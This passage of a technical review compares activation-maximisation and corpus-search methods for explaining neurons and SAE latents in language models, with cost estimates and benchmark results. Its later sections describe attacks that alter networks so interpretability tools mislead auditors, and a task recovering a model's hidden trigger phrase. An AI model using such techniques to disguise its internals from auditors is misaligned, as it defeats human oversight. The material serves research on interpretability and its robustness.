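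At two bytes per activation, the neurons of Pythia-12B produce about 1.5 megabytes of data per token, so storing every activation for 500 million tokens would take about 740 terabytes. If the pipeline saves only the corpus positions and activations of each neuron's 64 top examples, it needs less than 300 megabytes.

Researchers therefore usually discard most of what they compute. *Llama Scope* (2024), which trained SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, notes that the activations at one location take up 4,096 times as much space as the text. It generated them during training instead of saving them beforehand. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) kept at most 100 examples for each neuron of GPT-2 small. To preserve some variety, it took the first 100 that reached 75% of the neuron's highest activation, not the 100 highest. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) mostly stores averages, and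 keeps the activations of individual prompts for only a sample of its concepts. Keeping them for every concept would have taken 890 gigabytes instead of 147.

There are ways to reduce the storage without losing the ability to study new groups:

- Latents are zero on most tokens, and a pipeline can skip the zeros. *Circuit Insights* stored 24 million tokens in about 12 gigabytes per layer, where a full table would have taken nearly 800. Neurons offer no such saving in models where they are seldom exactly zero.
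- A pipeline can store the residual stream and recompute a layer's neurons from it when needed. In Pythia-12B, this would cut the 740 terabytes to about 185, because each layer has four neurons for every dimension of the residual stream.
- An index can narrow down which inputs to run again. For each neuron, the one that He and colleagues built sorts the images into bands of similar activation and stores only the bands. To answer a question about a group, the system runs the network on images from the most promising bands, and stops once no remaining image could change the result.

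For an image classifier with 10,000 images, rerunning the network on every image took about two minutes per question, and storing every activation took 1.35 terabytes. The index used less than 20% of full storage and answered some questions up to 63 times faster. If the same proportion held for Pythia-12B, the index would still need nearly 150 terabytes.

Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data to produce Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and related tools for its Gemma 3 models. That is roughly 150 times the estimate for Pythia-12B, so an organisation with such resources could store a complete record, but most research groups could not.

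Optimisation needs less computation than a new corpus scan when a researcher chooses a few groups after the first scan. The new scan takes 500 million tokens, whereas an EPO run takes less than one million per group. This supports the argument of Cardoso and colleagues that corpus search requires a prohibitive amount of computation for circuits (sets of components that work together) and for collections of latents. The advantage disappears if the researcher can list hundreds of such groups before running one new scan for all of them.

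### Several versions of a model

All these figures are for one set of weights. For V versions of a model, optimisation takes V · N · C tokens and corpus search takes V · D, so both totals grow in proportion to V and the break-even number of targets per version does not change. EPO runs for a base model and a fine-tuned model, both the size of Pythia-12B, would together need about 82,000 GPU-hours.

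Model families come in many versions. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the collection has SAEs for every layer of every Gemma 3 model up to 27 billion weights. Each base-model SAE also has a counterpart trained further for the instruction-tuned version, so every size has at least two sets of latents to explain.

After a model has been fine-tuned, a researcher can test the old texts before searching again. Running one twelve-token text for each neuron of Pythia-12B would take only 8.8 million tokens. But a text that still activates its neuron might no longer be the best one, and the test would not reveal new inputs that activate the neuron more strongly.

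### What a faster search would change

Running searches for many neurons in parallel would use more of the GPU's capacity and reduce the time per run, perhaps by a large factor, but it would not reduce the number of tokens per run. Faster hardware would also speed up the corpus search, so the comparison between the two methods would stay roughly the same.

A search can also use fewer tokens. The GCG settings of Cardoso and colleagues reduce C to at most 96,000, which raises the break-even point against a corpus search of 500 million tokens to at least 5,200 targets. If the search does not reward fluency, it can also stop each forward pass at the target's layer. This saves about half the computation, averaged over all layers, while a corpus search that covers every layer cannot stop early.

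These savings reduce the computation needed for each target, but the total still grows in proportion to the number of targets. An optimiser limited to the same total number of tokens as a 500-million-token scan could process only 678 tokens for each neuron in Pythia-12B. That is enough to test 56 twelve-token texts, while EPO tests 256 in a single iteration.

The gap in computation between scanning a corpus and optimising a text for every neuron widens as models grow. A transformer with L layers and a residual stream of d dimensions has about 4dL neurons and 12d²L weights, and the computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights. Doubling both d and L therefore gives four times as many neurons and eight times as many weights. Scanning the same corpus then takes 8 times as much computation, while optimising a text for every neuron takes 32 times as much.

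Cardoso and colleagues contrast this with the search for jailbreaks, prompts that overcome a chatbot's safety training. A successful jailbreak works in many contexts, so it can justify hours of computation, whereas an optimised text concerns only one latent. They therefore ruled out search methods that call other language models or fine-tune the model.

All of these methods also need the model's activations, and EPO and GCG need its gradients too. Sending prompts and reading replies does not provide these, so if a model's weights are private, only its developer and people the developer gives access to its internals can run the methods.

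## Controlled comparisons of the search methods

The amount of compute a run uses matters only if the run finds texts that strongly activate its target. To compare algorithms on this, researchers run each one on the same set of targets and count how often one reaches a higher activation than another. Graham and colleagues and Cardoso and colleagues have both done this on a large scale, and they reach opposite conclusions about whether EPO or GCG searches better.

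Earlier work consisted of case studies. Shabalin and colleagues tried their version of EPO on latents of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 1 2B. On GPT-2, it found texts that activated latents more strongly than anything in a corpus of about 3 million tokens. On Gemma, the optimised texts for one latent were mostly about meetings, which changed the researchers' earlier interpretation that it responded to things being prohibited.

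Some results were misleading. For example, a text optimised for a latent that responds to repeated tokens contained "shenan", which was not repeated. Shabalin and colleagues think the search chose this token because the latent's direction makes the model more likely to predict it, which is different from the latent responding to it. Such cases were not compared with a rival method or scored by a fixed rule, so they show that EPO can work on latents but not how often it does.

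### ContextBench

ContextBench, the benchmark that Graham and colleagues built, has 205 latents, of which 102 come from Gemma 2 2B and the rest from Llama 3.1 8B. Graham and colleagues picked them by hand to vary in three respects:

- **Density** is the share of tokens that activate the latent. For Gemma, low means under 0.1% and high means over 0.5%.
- **Vocabulary diversity** is the range of tokens that activate it, from a single word to many related ones.
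- **Locality** describes whether the activation is concentrated on one token or spread over a passage, as with a latent for French text.

Three levels of each of the three factors give 27 combinations, and every combination has at least two latents. The selection favoured latents that looked interesting and excluded those active on more than 2% or less than 0.001% of tokens, so the win rates are not estimates for a typical latent. They are even less informative about raw neurons, because a search that reliably finds the strongest trigger of a polysemantic neuron could still miss all its other triggers.

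The comparison includes Graham and colleagues' two variants of EPO. Every 50 iterations, EPO-Assist shows GPT-4o the current texts, ranked by activation, and asks it for new ones. EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text. Every 15 iterations, EPO-Inpainting keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations and a random quarter of the others, and LLaDA replaces the rest. Both variants then continue EPO from the new texts.

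A text counts only if its cross-entropy is between 3 and 9. Text below 3 is often just a repeated word, and text above 9 is clearly not fluent. To put different latents on one scale, Graham and colleagues divide each activation by the latent's highest activation in Neuronpedia's corpus examples. A score of 1 therefore means that a text activates the latent as strongly as the top corpus example does.

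| Method | Average score | Beats top examples | Beats GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 3.11 | 95.1% | 92.4% |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 94.9% | 93.7% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 96.9% | 92.4% |
| GCG | 2.11 | 68.8% | – |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.45 | 17.3% | 17.9% |
| Top examples | 0.85 | – | 31.2% |

These percentages appear to cover only the Gemma latents, because they match an appendix table for that half of the benchmark almost exactly. The only difference is the table's figure of 95.9% for EPO against top examples. GCG produced an eligible text for only 80 latents, so its comparisons use fewer cases.

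EPO-Assist beat plain EPO on 57% of latents, and EPO-Inpainting did so on 60%. The 95% confidence intervals start at 47% and 50.5% respectively, so the evidence that EPO-Assist improves on plain EPO is weak. The variants gained most on latents with a diverse vocabulary.

The win rates are more trustworthy than the average scores. One top example has a score of 35, although by definition none should exceed 1, so the benchmark's measurements disagree with Neuronpedia's reference values for at least some latents. A few such cases can distort an average.

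GPT-4o did badly even though it had seen the top examples and Neuronpedia's description of each latent. Sometimes this was because the description was inadequate. One latent responded mostly to the number "1", which the description did not convey, and GPT-4o missed this while the EPO methods found it. The top examples for another latent suggested that it responded to present-day celebrities, but EPO reached higher activations with famous people from the past.

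Two further tasks in ContextBench target the model's output. In one, the search rewrites a sentence in a short story so that the model predicts a chosen word. GPT-4o, which was free to use the word's meaning, beat EPO on 87.5% of the stories. EPO had simply inserted the word in eight of 20 sampled cases. In the other task, EPO searched for the secret phrase that makes a fine-tuned model give wrong answers. It recovered one-token phrases in 5.1% of attempts and never recovered longer ones.

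### ADAPT

Cardoso and colleagues used 486 latents from Gemma 2 2B, 81 from each of six layers ranging from layer 3 to layer 25. They adopted the three properties from ContextBench but calculated them from Neuronpedia's data instead of judging them by eye. For locality, for example, they divided a latent's highest activation in a passage by the sum of its activations in that passage, then averaged this ratio over the latent's top examples. A passage with activations of 0, 8, 0 and 2 on its four tokens would have a ratio of 0.8.

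They score each result in two ways. The activation ratio divides the activation of the optimised text by that of the latent's top example, much as ContextBench does. The activation rank compares the text's activation with those of the latent's 15 top examples, and runs from 1 (higher than all of them) to 16 (higher than none). The rank is less sensitive than the ratio to an extreme value in either the search or the corpus.

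Their own algorithm, ADAPT, combines beam search with GCG:

1. Beam search supplies the starting texts. It begins from 5,000 one-token texts and extends the best ones with tokens that the model considers likely. It can also insert tokens in the middle, which avoids the strings of repetitions that plain beam search tends to produce.
2. In each of 25 iterations, the algorithm picks one of two ways to change the texts. It either swaps tokens using the gradient estimate, as GCG does, or draws replacements from the model's own predictions. Every text gets 32 altered copies.
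3. The texts belong to three separate groups, each of which always keeps its two best texts. The other places go to the candidates that improved most on their group's previous best, up to a limit per group, so that one early success cannot take over the whole population.
4. A penalty for low fluency grows during the run.

The weight of the penalty at iteration t is

λ(t) = λ_max / (1 + exp(−s · (t − t_mid)))

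where λ_max is 3, t_mid is the iteration at which the weight rises fastest, and s sets how sudden the rise is. If t_mid were 12 and s were 0.5, the weight would be 0.03 at iteration 3, 1.5 at iteration 12 and 2.97 at iteration 21. The search is therefore almost free to ignore fluency at first.

ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the latents, EPO on 78.6% and beam search on 84.0%. GCG beat beam search on 56.4%. Among the older methods, GCG did best in the early layers and beam search was slightly ahead in the last ones. ADAPT, which uses both, matched or beat every other method in all six layers, and GCG succeeded where ADAPT failed on only a few latents.

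The budgets were only roughly equal. GCG improved six texts for 50 iterations and tested 9,600 candidates. ADAPT worked with 10 texts when it used gradients and 20 when it did not, so its main loop tested about 12,000 candidates, and its opening beam search added thousands more. The extra candidates may explain part of its lead over GCG, but they cannot explain all of its success, because plain beam search tested about 41,000 and did worst against ADAPT.

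Two experiments on GCG support the design. In one, Cardoso and colleagues drew replacement tokens at random from the whole vocabulary and found that improvements were more common among the tokens that the gradient estimate ranked highly. Although the estimate is noisy, it does carry some information about which swaps are good, which is a reason to mix gradient swaps with other kinds rather than drop them.

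The experiment on starting texts used 50 latents from the last three layers, with more weight on those that were difficult for GCG. Cardoso and colleagues measured difficulty as the highest corpus activation divided by GCG's average activation over all its runs and iterations, so a latent on which GCG averaged half the corpus maximum has a difficulty of 2. For each latent, they started three runs from a text that the model had written and three from random tokens. The runs that started from the model's text did better, which supports starting with beam search. Results also varied widely between runs, which supports keeping several groups. Both experiments reveal weaknesses in GCG, but Cardoso and colleagues did not remove the parts of ADAPT one at a time, which would be necessary to learn how much each part contributes.

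They also ran ADAPT on pairs of latents, which produced the "Stark magnet" text. ADAPT worked when one latent responded to a few specific tokens and the other to a broad topic. Pairing a latent for words such as "bit" and "little" with one for Marvel films gave "nearby Avenger/avenulla Rd Avengers is bits". A third text combined magnetism with the token "syn". They report these three successful texts but not how many pairs failed, so the success rate is unknown.

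### Why the rankings of EPO and GCG conflict

EPO beats GCG on 92.4% of latents in ContextBench, but GCG beats EPO on 63.2% in the ADAPT study. The studies use the same model and collection of SAEs but differ in almost every other respect.

| | Graham and colleagues | Cardoso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible texts | Cross-entropy from 3 to 9 | All |
| GCG | One text at a time, three starts | Best of six independent texts |
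| EPO | Population of 8, three starts | Population of 6 |
| Iterations | 150 | 50 |
| Length in tokens | 36 | 10 for GCG, 8 to 15 for EPO |
| Activation measured at | The most active token | The last token |

Only 124 of GCG's 306 texts fell within the fluency range that ContextBench permits, compared with 754 of EPO's 838. ContextBench excludes gibberish texts even when their activations are very high, whereas Cardoso and colleagues give them full credit.

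A side experiment in ContextBench shows how much the rule can matter. On the story task, Graham and colleagues replaced GPT-4o in EPO-Assist with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The average effect on the model's prediction fell from 2.18 to 1.71, but the texts became more fluent (cross-entropy fell from 8.46 to 5.38). The GPT-4o-mini version won 60% of the time under the fluency rule, despite its smaller average effect.

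Fluency does not fully explain EPO's advantage. In ContextBench, EPO's average score over all texts, including those outside the range, was still higher than GCG's, at 3.33 against 2.18. The number of attempts probably matters too, because EPO worked on eight texts at once and GCG on one, so EPO could test many more candidates and enter more texts in the comparison.

In the ADAPT study, both methods had six texts, 32 candidates per text and 50 iterations. GCG ran six separate searches, and the best result was reported. EPO's six texts competed with one another and, according to Cardoso and colleagues, quickly became minor variations on a single text, some more fluent and some more activating. Because results depend so much on luck, the best of six separate searches has a clear advantage over one search with six variants.

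Another result from Graham and colleagues fits this explanation. When they repeated the comparison with the objective changed to the average activation over the whole text, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of latents, even with the fluency rule in force. This time GCG had produced 2,391 texts and EPO 1,196. The method with more texts did better in both experiments, but the change of objective may also have contributed, so this evidence is only suggestive. A fair test would give both methods the same number of independent starts and score the results with and without the fluency rule.

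EPO is the safer option for someone who needs readable text. For someone who wants the highest activation on a fixed budget, the evidence so far favours running several separate searches and using ADAPT rather than plain GCG.

### Whether a fluency penalty helps

Cardoso and colleagues tested whether a penalty for low fluency steers the search away from poor local maxima and whether it makes the results easier to interpret.

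The first test added a constant penalty to GCG, with weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9, on the 50 difficult latents. Higher weights led to lower activations across the whole set. This is good evidence that a constant penalty does not help the search, but EPO's method of running several penalties side by side still might.

For the second, three raters, one of them an author, judged texts for 60 latents. They saw an explanation of each latent, its top examples and three optimised texts in random order, one each from GCG, GCG with a penalty of 1, and ADAPT. They rated each text from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the examples). Agreement was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement).

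For GCG, the correlation between activation and rating was r = 0.645, so differences in activation account for about 42% of the variation in ratings. Texts whose activation exceeded the corpus maximum were nearly always interpretable, even though the search had not rewarded fluency. Adding the penalty made no significant difference to the ratings. ADAPT's texts received significantly higher ratings than GCG's.

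Fifty of the 60 latents came from the set weighted towards those that were difficult for GCG, which probably exaggerates ADAPT's lead. The other ten all had an activation ratio above 1, and adding such cases can strengthen a correlation. ADAPT also starts from text to which the model assigns high probability and later penalises low fluency, so its higher ratings may come from more natural text as well as higher activation. Because a rating of 5 requires a match with the top examples, a text that revealed something absent from the corpus could score at most 4.

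Graham and colleagues instead asked five annotators to rate how natural 80 texts from the story task sounded. The average ratings followed cross-entropy closely, with a rank correlation of 0.94, so cross-entropy is a good measure of whether a text reads naturally. The penalty made no difference to whether a reader can tell from a text what the latent responds to, which is a separate question.

The strongest reason to want fluent text is that gibberish may put the model in an unusual state. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) used GCG to find strings that had the same effect on a model's output as ordinary prompts. The optimised strings relied on tokens that were rare in the training data, and one token usually had far more effect than the rest. A simple classifier could distinguish the two kinds of prompt with high accuracy from a small number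 of the model's activations.

The model does not necessarily process gibberish by a separate mechanism. When Melamed and colleagues set the most distinctive activations to zero, this impaired the processing of ordinary and optimised prompts about equally in most layers. Their searches also targeted the model's output, which can often be changed in many ways. Cardoso and colleagues argue that a search that targets a single latent allows fewer such shortcuts, because the objective already specifies which part of the model must respond.

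Fluency penalties can also introduce errors. Shabalin and colleagues found that their texts kept starting with fragments such as "increa" and "secon". Gemma gives these a high probability at the start of a text, so the penalty favoured them. The researchers solved this by placing the usual opening of a chat message before each text.

Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, used EPO to find prompts that move a model's activations away from a trait such as sycophancy, in three models with 4 to 8 billion weights. The most effective prompts were often fragmented, multilingual or incoherent, so they report results along the whole trade-off between effect and fluency instead of choosing a cut-off. Starting from a short phrase such as "Please answer honestly" gave more fluent prompts with little loss of effect. Like ADAPT's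 beam search, this makes the text more natural by changing the starting point, without a heavier penalty.

### Comparisons with corpus search and on a larger model

The top examples in both benchmarks come from Neuronpedia's corpus of 4.7 million tokens. If the EPO runs in ContextBench tested 32 copies of each text, as Thompson and colleagues did, they processed about 4.1 million tokens for each latent. A win rate of 95% therefore shows that EPO can beat a small corpus when both methods process a similar number of tokens for one latent. It does not show that EPO would beat a corpus search that processed as many tokens as the EPO runs for all 102 latents combined, about 420 million.

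A more recent comparison uses a larger corpus and a much larger model. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to write texts that excite a given direction in the original model. They scored each text by the cosine similarity between the direction and the original model's activation at the best-matching token, so a text cannot score well just by making all activations larger. Most of the targets were activations that the model had produced on web documents, not latents.

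The trained generator beat GCG, EPO and a search of a 10-million-token corpus by a wide margin. GCG and EPO took 82 and 280 times as much GPU time per target as generating 64 texts with the trained generator, so De Schamphelaere and colleagues ran them on only 64 targets. These ratios leave out the GPU time needed to train the generator. The corpus size matches the roughly 10 million activations used to train the generator, which makes the comparison fairer than most, though training also needs backward passes that a corpus search does not.

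In a related test with 400 targets, the generator's first attempt reached an average similarity of 0.80, the best of 64 attempts reached 0.87, and corpus search reached 0.60. Each doubling of the corpus added about 0.025 in the main test. If that rate continued, a search would need eight more doublings, or about 2.6 billion tokens, to match the generator's first attempt. A separate language model assigned the generated texts slightly higher probability than the original passages, and taking the best of more attempts did not make the texts less fluent. Texts can therefore score highly and still be fluent, at least when a model has learned to write them instead of assembling them one swap at a time.

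SAE latents were harder targets. Sets of eight generated texts activated 89% of the latents that De Schamphelaere and colleagues had held out from training, but exceeded the highest corpus activation for only 30%. EPO had a far higher success rate in ContextBench, but that test used a small model, a small corpus and a separate search for each latent, with raw activation as the objective, so the two figures are not directly comparable. They still suggest that optimised text does not reliably beat corpus examples. Stronger activation did not lead to better explanations here either, since an automated explainer described latents less accurately from the generated texts than from corpus passages.

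## Checks on whether the strongest input explains the neuron

A text that strongly activates a neuron explains it only if the text helps someone predict how the neuron responds to other texts. Most direct tests of this have used image networks. There is less evidence from language models, and the most detailed of it concerns two neurons in Pythia-12B.

### Two neurons in Pythia-12B

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on L10.N5 (neuron 5 in layer 10), the "for example" neuron described earlier. The runs took more than three hours of GPU time in total, and their peak activations ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among readable texts, defined here as those with a cross-entropy below 5, the best activation in a run ranged from 0 to 8.6.

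The spread matters because example phrases dominate only above an activation of 5. The run that peaked at 2.4 ended below that level, where the triggers are mixed, and someone who had done only that run would have had little reason to link the neuron to example phrases.

The table shows how some of the stronger texts ended.

| End of the text | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 |
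| "(ie example, if" | 6.71 | 3.81 |
| "Exsample" | 5.04 | 3.89 |
| "(For exampl," | 8.06 | 6.85 |
| "for EX'd example" | 8.85 | 7.25 |
| "(so for example" | 10.13 | 7.68 |
| "ejemplo" | 7.64 | 9.66 |

These results convincingly identify what the neuron responds to, and the Spanish word shows that it is not limited to English. It is less clear how the neuron combines several cues. Adding up evidence from several phrases would explain odd combinations such as "ie for example", but the two strongest texts, at 10.16 and 10.13, ended with a plain "example," and "so for example". The phrase "so for example" reached only 7.34 in a different text, so the words before it, which read like nonsense in the stronger case, must account for much of the difference. A fairer test would compare the activations for "ie", "for example" and "ie for example" in the same sentence, which takes three forward passes.

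EPO found texts that activated L3.N1000, a neuron in layer 3, more strongly than the best corpus passage, which reached 4.6. But even the strongest texts didn't make clear what the neuron responds to. They included words for components ("nodal", "modules", "subsystem"), list markers such as "1:" and "2:", and the word "depending".

EPO's advantage over corpus search can also disappear when the text has to be readable. For L10.N5, EPO's texts at a cross-entropy of 4 still scored 1 to 1.5 higher than the best passages from 500 million tokens of the Pile. In a broader test, Thompson and colleagues compared EPO with a search of 100 million tokens, using 50 random directions in the residual stream at each of seven layers. EPO found stronger inputs when any text was allowed, but corpus search did slightly better when they counted only texts with a cross-entropy below 6. At the published settings,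 one EPO run for each of the 350 directions would test about 323 million tokens, more than three times the corpus. The extra computation therefore helped in this test only when unusual text was allowed, though random directions may not behave like neurons.

### Top examples that depend on the corpus

Corpus search can mislead in a different way, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran an ordinary search for top examples, but on the 768 numbers in BERT's final-layer vector for a special token at the start of each input, rather than on feed-forward neurons. Researchers often use this vector as a summary of the whole sentence.

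Bolukbasi and colleagues searched three sets of text for the inputs that most strongly activated unit 221. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the top ones asked about the meaning of songs. Among 58,645 passages from Wikipedia, they began with dates and reported events such as a battle or a record contract. The top sentences from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Each set on its own suggests a clear meaning for the unit, but the three meanings differ.

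To find out how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top examples or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of units' top examples and in 14% of the random sets. Units averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across four corpora. Random directions in BERT's activation space produced patterns about as often as units did (82%), so a coherent list of top examples is weak evidence that a unit has a meaning of its own.

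Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how sentences are arranged in BERT's representation space. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentence furthest in a given direction tends to have similar neighbours, which fill the rest of the list. Different corpora occupy different regions of the space, so the furthest sentences in each corpus have different subjects. A few outliers also appear in many of the lists. One question about a Dr. Dre lyric was among the top ten sentences for 56 of the 768 units. However, the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most unusual sentences.

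Some units did have a more stable relation to particular words. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from band to band. In a single corpus, this happened for 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs, against 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four corpora for 1.9% of pairs, still far more than chance would produce. A list of ten top examples could easily miss such a relation because it shows only the highest activations.

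Merging the corpora might not solve the problem. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top-ten activations from two corpora, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, a merged top ten would come entirely from one corpus. Keeping a separate list for each corpus avoids this.

The main experiment covered only BERT's final layer, though an informal look at layers 2 and 7 suggested the same problem. Optimised text avoids this dependence on a corpus but depends on where the search starts, and the runs on L10.N5 show that a single start can be just as unrepresentative as a single corpus.

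### Tests on image networks

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether optimised images help people predict activations. Participants saw reference images for one channel of GoogLeNet (a detector that the network applies at every position in an image), then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

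In the first experiment, the ten participants were right 82% of the time with optimised reference images and 92% of the time with real photographs that excited the channel. They also answered faster and more confidently with the photographs. A second experiment with 23 participants gave the same ranking. With only one reference image, participants were right 73% of the time with photographs and about 65% of the time with optimised images, so the advantage of photographs did not depend on showing a varied set. Experts did no better than lay people.

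This test was easy with either kind of image, because the two photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's range. It also tested predictions only for photographs, which may favour real examples. But people usually want an explanation so that they can predict responses to real input, and optimised images were supposed to help with this by isolating what causes the activation.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021) tested that causal claim directly. Participants predicted how covering part of an image, such as a dog's head, would change a unit's activation. They were right 68% of the time with optimised images and 60% with no reference images. Optimised images offered no substantial advantage over simpler kinds of visualisation.

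One possible reason is that the network processes optimised images differently from real ones. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) compared the activations that optimised and real images of the same class produced in each layer of GoogLeNet. They scored similarity on a scale where 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Optimised images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and higher only in later layers. The test covered only units in the last layer, where the correct class is known.

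Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing a unit's strongest input does not guarantee accurate predictions for other inputs. Suppose that a unit's activation runs from 0 to 10, and a researcher knows the inputs that produce both extremes. For a new input, the safest prediction is 5, which could be wrong by as much as 5. The researcher could have made the same prediction without seeing either input. Knowing that the unit belongs to a neural network does not reduce the largest possible error, because another network can have the same extremes and behave differently in between. The proof concerns the worst case, so it is compatible with the 82% accuracy that Borowski and colleagues measured on a trained network.

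### Changing the explanation without changing the output

Someone who controls a network can deliberately make its visualisations misleading. Geirhos and colleagues added a small classifier to GoogLeNet that distinguished photographs from optimised images with 99.5% accuracy. The altered unit still responded normally to photographs, for example to those of feathers, but it responded to optimised images as an unrelated unit would, so activation maximisation produced a picture of a doughnut. Altering every unit in the last layer this way reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second technique, which needs no classifier, they made all 512 units in a layer of another network produce nearly identical images, with no loss of accuracy.

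A neuron's top examples can also be manipulated. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the image classifier AlexNet. They aimed to stop each channel from responding to the images that had most activated it, while keeping the network's outputs the same. They replaced the top images for a whole layer, and the network lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy. In another version, photographs of goldfish became top images for many unrelated channels. The optimised images for the channels hardly changed in either case. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) presented an attack that altered both the top images and the optimised images at once, with less than 1% loss of accuracy.

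The units that Geirhos and colleagues altered still responded to photographs as before, so the optimised images misrepresented what activated them. The fine-tuning by Nanfack and colleagues changed how the channels responded. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the rank correlation between a channel's responses before and after the attack averaged only 0.53. The new top images therefore partly reflected a real change in what activated the channels.

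That distinction would not help an auditor who judges a whole network by its top examples. Nanfack and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet so that men and women appeared more equally among the top images of 200 units, but the gender bias in the network's predictions stayed almost the same.

### Which findings apply to text

The argument about maxima applies equally to text, since two neurons can share their strongest text and differ on everything else. For example, the strongest texts for L10.N5 don't reveal the mixed triggers at activations below 5.

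Some evidence also suggests that optimised inputs to language models are far from ordinary ones. Baeumel and colleagues found that their optimised vectors and real word embeddings lay in separate parts of BERT's embedding space. The vectors were only about 1.3 times as long as the embeddings of the best words, so length alone does not explain why they activated the units so much more. For texts made of real tokens, the closest evidence comes from Melamed and colleagues, who used a classifier to recognise optimised prompts, though those prompts targeted the model's output rather than a single neuron. It would be easy to compare a text optimised for one neuron with that neuron's top examples, layer by layer, because this needs only one forward pass per text.

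None of the text studies discussed so far asked people to predict a neuron's activation on new passages, so the result of Borowski and colleagues is untested for language models. The people who rated ADAPT's texts judged only how clear a pattern was. De Schamphelaere and colleagues came closer to such a test with their automated explainer, which described latents better from corpus passages than from generated texts.

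The manipulation studies all used image networks, but the fine-tuning attack does not depend on images, so a similar attack on a language model's top examples seems feasible. The switching circuit must reliably recognise optimised inputs. It could probably detect gibberish easily, but fluent text would be harder. This is a reason to want fluent inputs even if fluency does not make the results easier to interpret.

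### Adding other kinds of example, and the cost

People who use optimisation can accept most of this criticism and still want to know how a model handles input that its corpus lacks. Users make spelling mistakes, and some write deliberately strange prompts to get round a model's safeguards. Thompson and colleagues defend optimised text on these grounds. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend using optimised images alongside real examples to explore a network, but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

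Optimising several inputs together, with a penalty for similarity, can give a fuller account of what a neuron detects. In an example from *Feature Visualization*, a single optimised image suggested that a neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. A more varied set included images without eyes, which pointed to fur texture instead. Real examples supported this, including a spoon with a fur-like texture. The penalty can also introduce irrelevant details, because any difference between two images will satisfy it. For text, Thompson and colleagues would like a search that finds inputs exciting a neuron through different earlier parts of the model, since two phrases can look quite different and still excite it through the same parts.

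Each addition multiplies the number of searches. The table applies the earlier estimate of 200 seconds per EPO run to all 737,280 neurons of Pythia-12B, assuming each extra text needs a full run.

| What the researcher wants | Runs per neuron | GPU-hours (calculated) | With corpus search |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strongest text | 1 | 41,000 | One pass |
| Four diverse texts | 4 | 164,000 | Same pass, skipping similar passages |
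| The best of five starts | 5 | 205,000 | Not needed |
| Texts at five activation levels | 5 | 205,000 | Same pass |
| Four diverse texts, each the best of five starts | 20 | 819,000 | Same pass, skipping similar passages |

Five starts may not be enough. If half of all runs on a neuron like L10.N5 got past the mixed triggers, five runs would give a 97% chance that at least one did. If only a fifth did, it would take 14 runs to reach 95%. For gated neurons, whose activations can be strongly negative, searching in both directions doubles the number of runs. Borowski and colleagues found that people predicted activations better when they also saw the images that activated a channel least, so the negative search may be worthwhile.

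Optimisation is poorly suited to finding texts that activate a neuron moderately. A search could target an activation of a, for instance by maximising −|f(t) − a|, but far more texts produce a moderate activation than an extreme one, so the search would return an arbitrary one. A corpus shows which of these texts are common. One pass over the corpus could keep 64 passages from each of ten activation bands for every neuron in Pythia-12B, and saving their positions and activations would take less than 3 gigabytes.

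It takes only a little more compute to guard against the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found. Scanning four corpora of 500 million tokens each would take about 120 GPU-hours at EPO's processing rate.

Testing a hypothesis about a neuron on new text takes less compute than running another search. Automated scoring of descriptions does this at scale, and a researcher can do it by hand for a single neuron. One EPO run tests 76,800 candidate texts of twelve tokens each. The same number of forward passes could measure the neuron's response to as many sentences chosen to try to disprove the hypothesis.

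## Large-scale description of neurons from corpus examples

Testing a hypothesis about one neuron on new text is easy, but a model has hundreds of thousands of neurons. To cover them all, researchers usually use other language models to form and test the hypotheses. They first run one corpus search to find the top examples for every neuron. A language model, the explainer, then writes a description of each neuron based on its top examples. Another model, the scorer, uses the description to predict the neuron's activations on new passages. The closer these predictions are to the real activations, the higher the description's score.

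### One neuron from start to finish

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the research lab Transluce, describes every neuron of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open chat model. One of its examples is neuron 8883 in layer 31.

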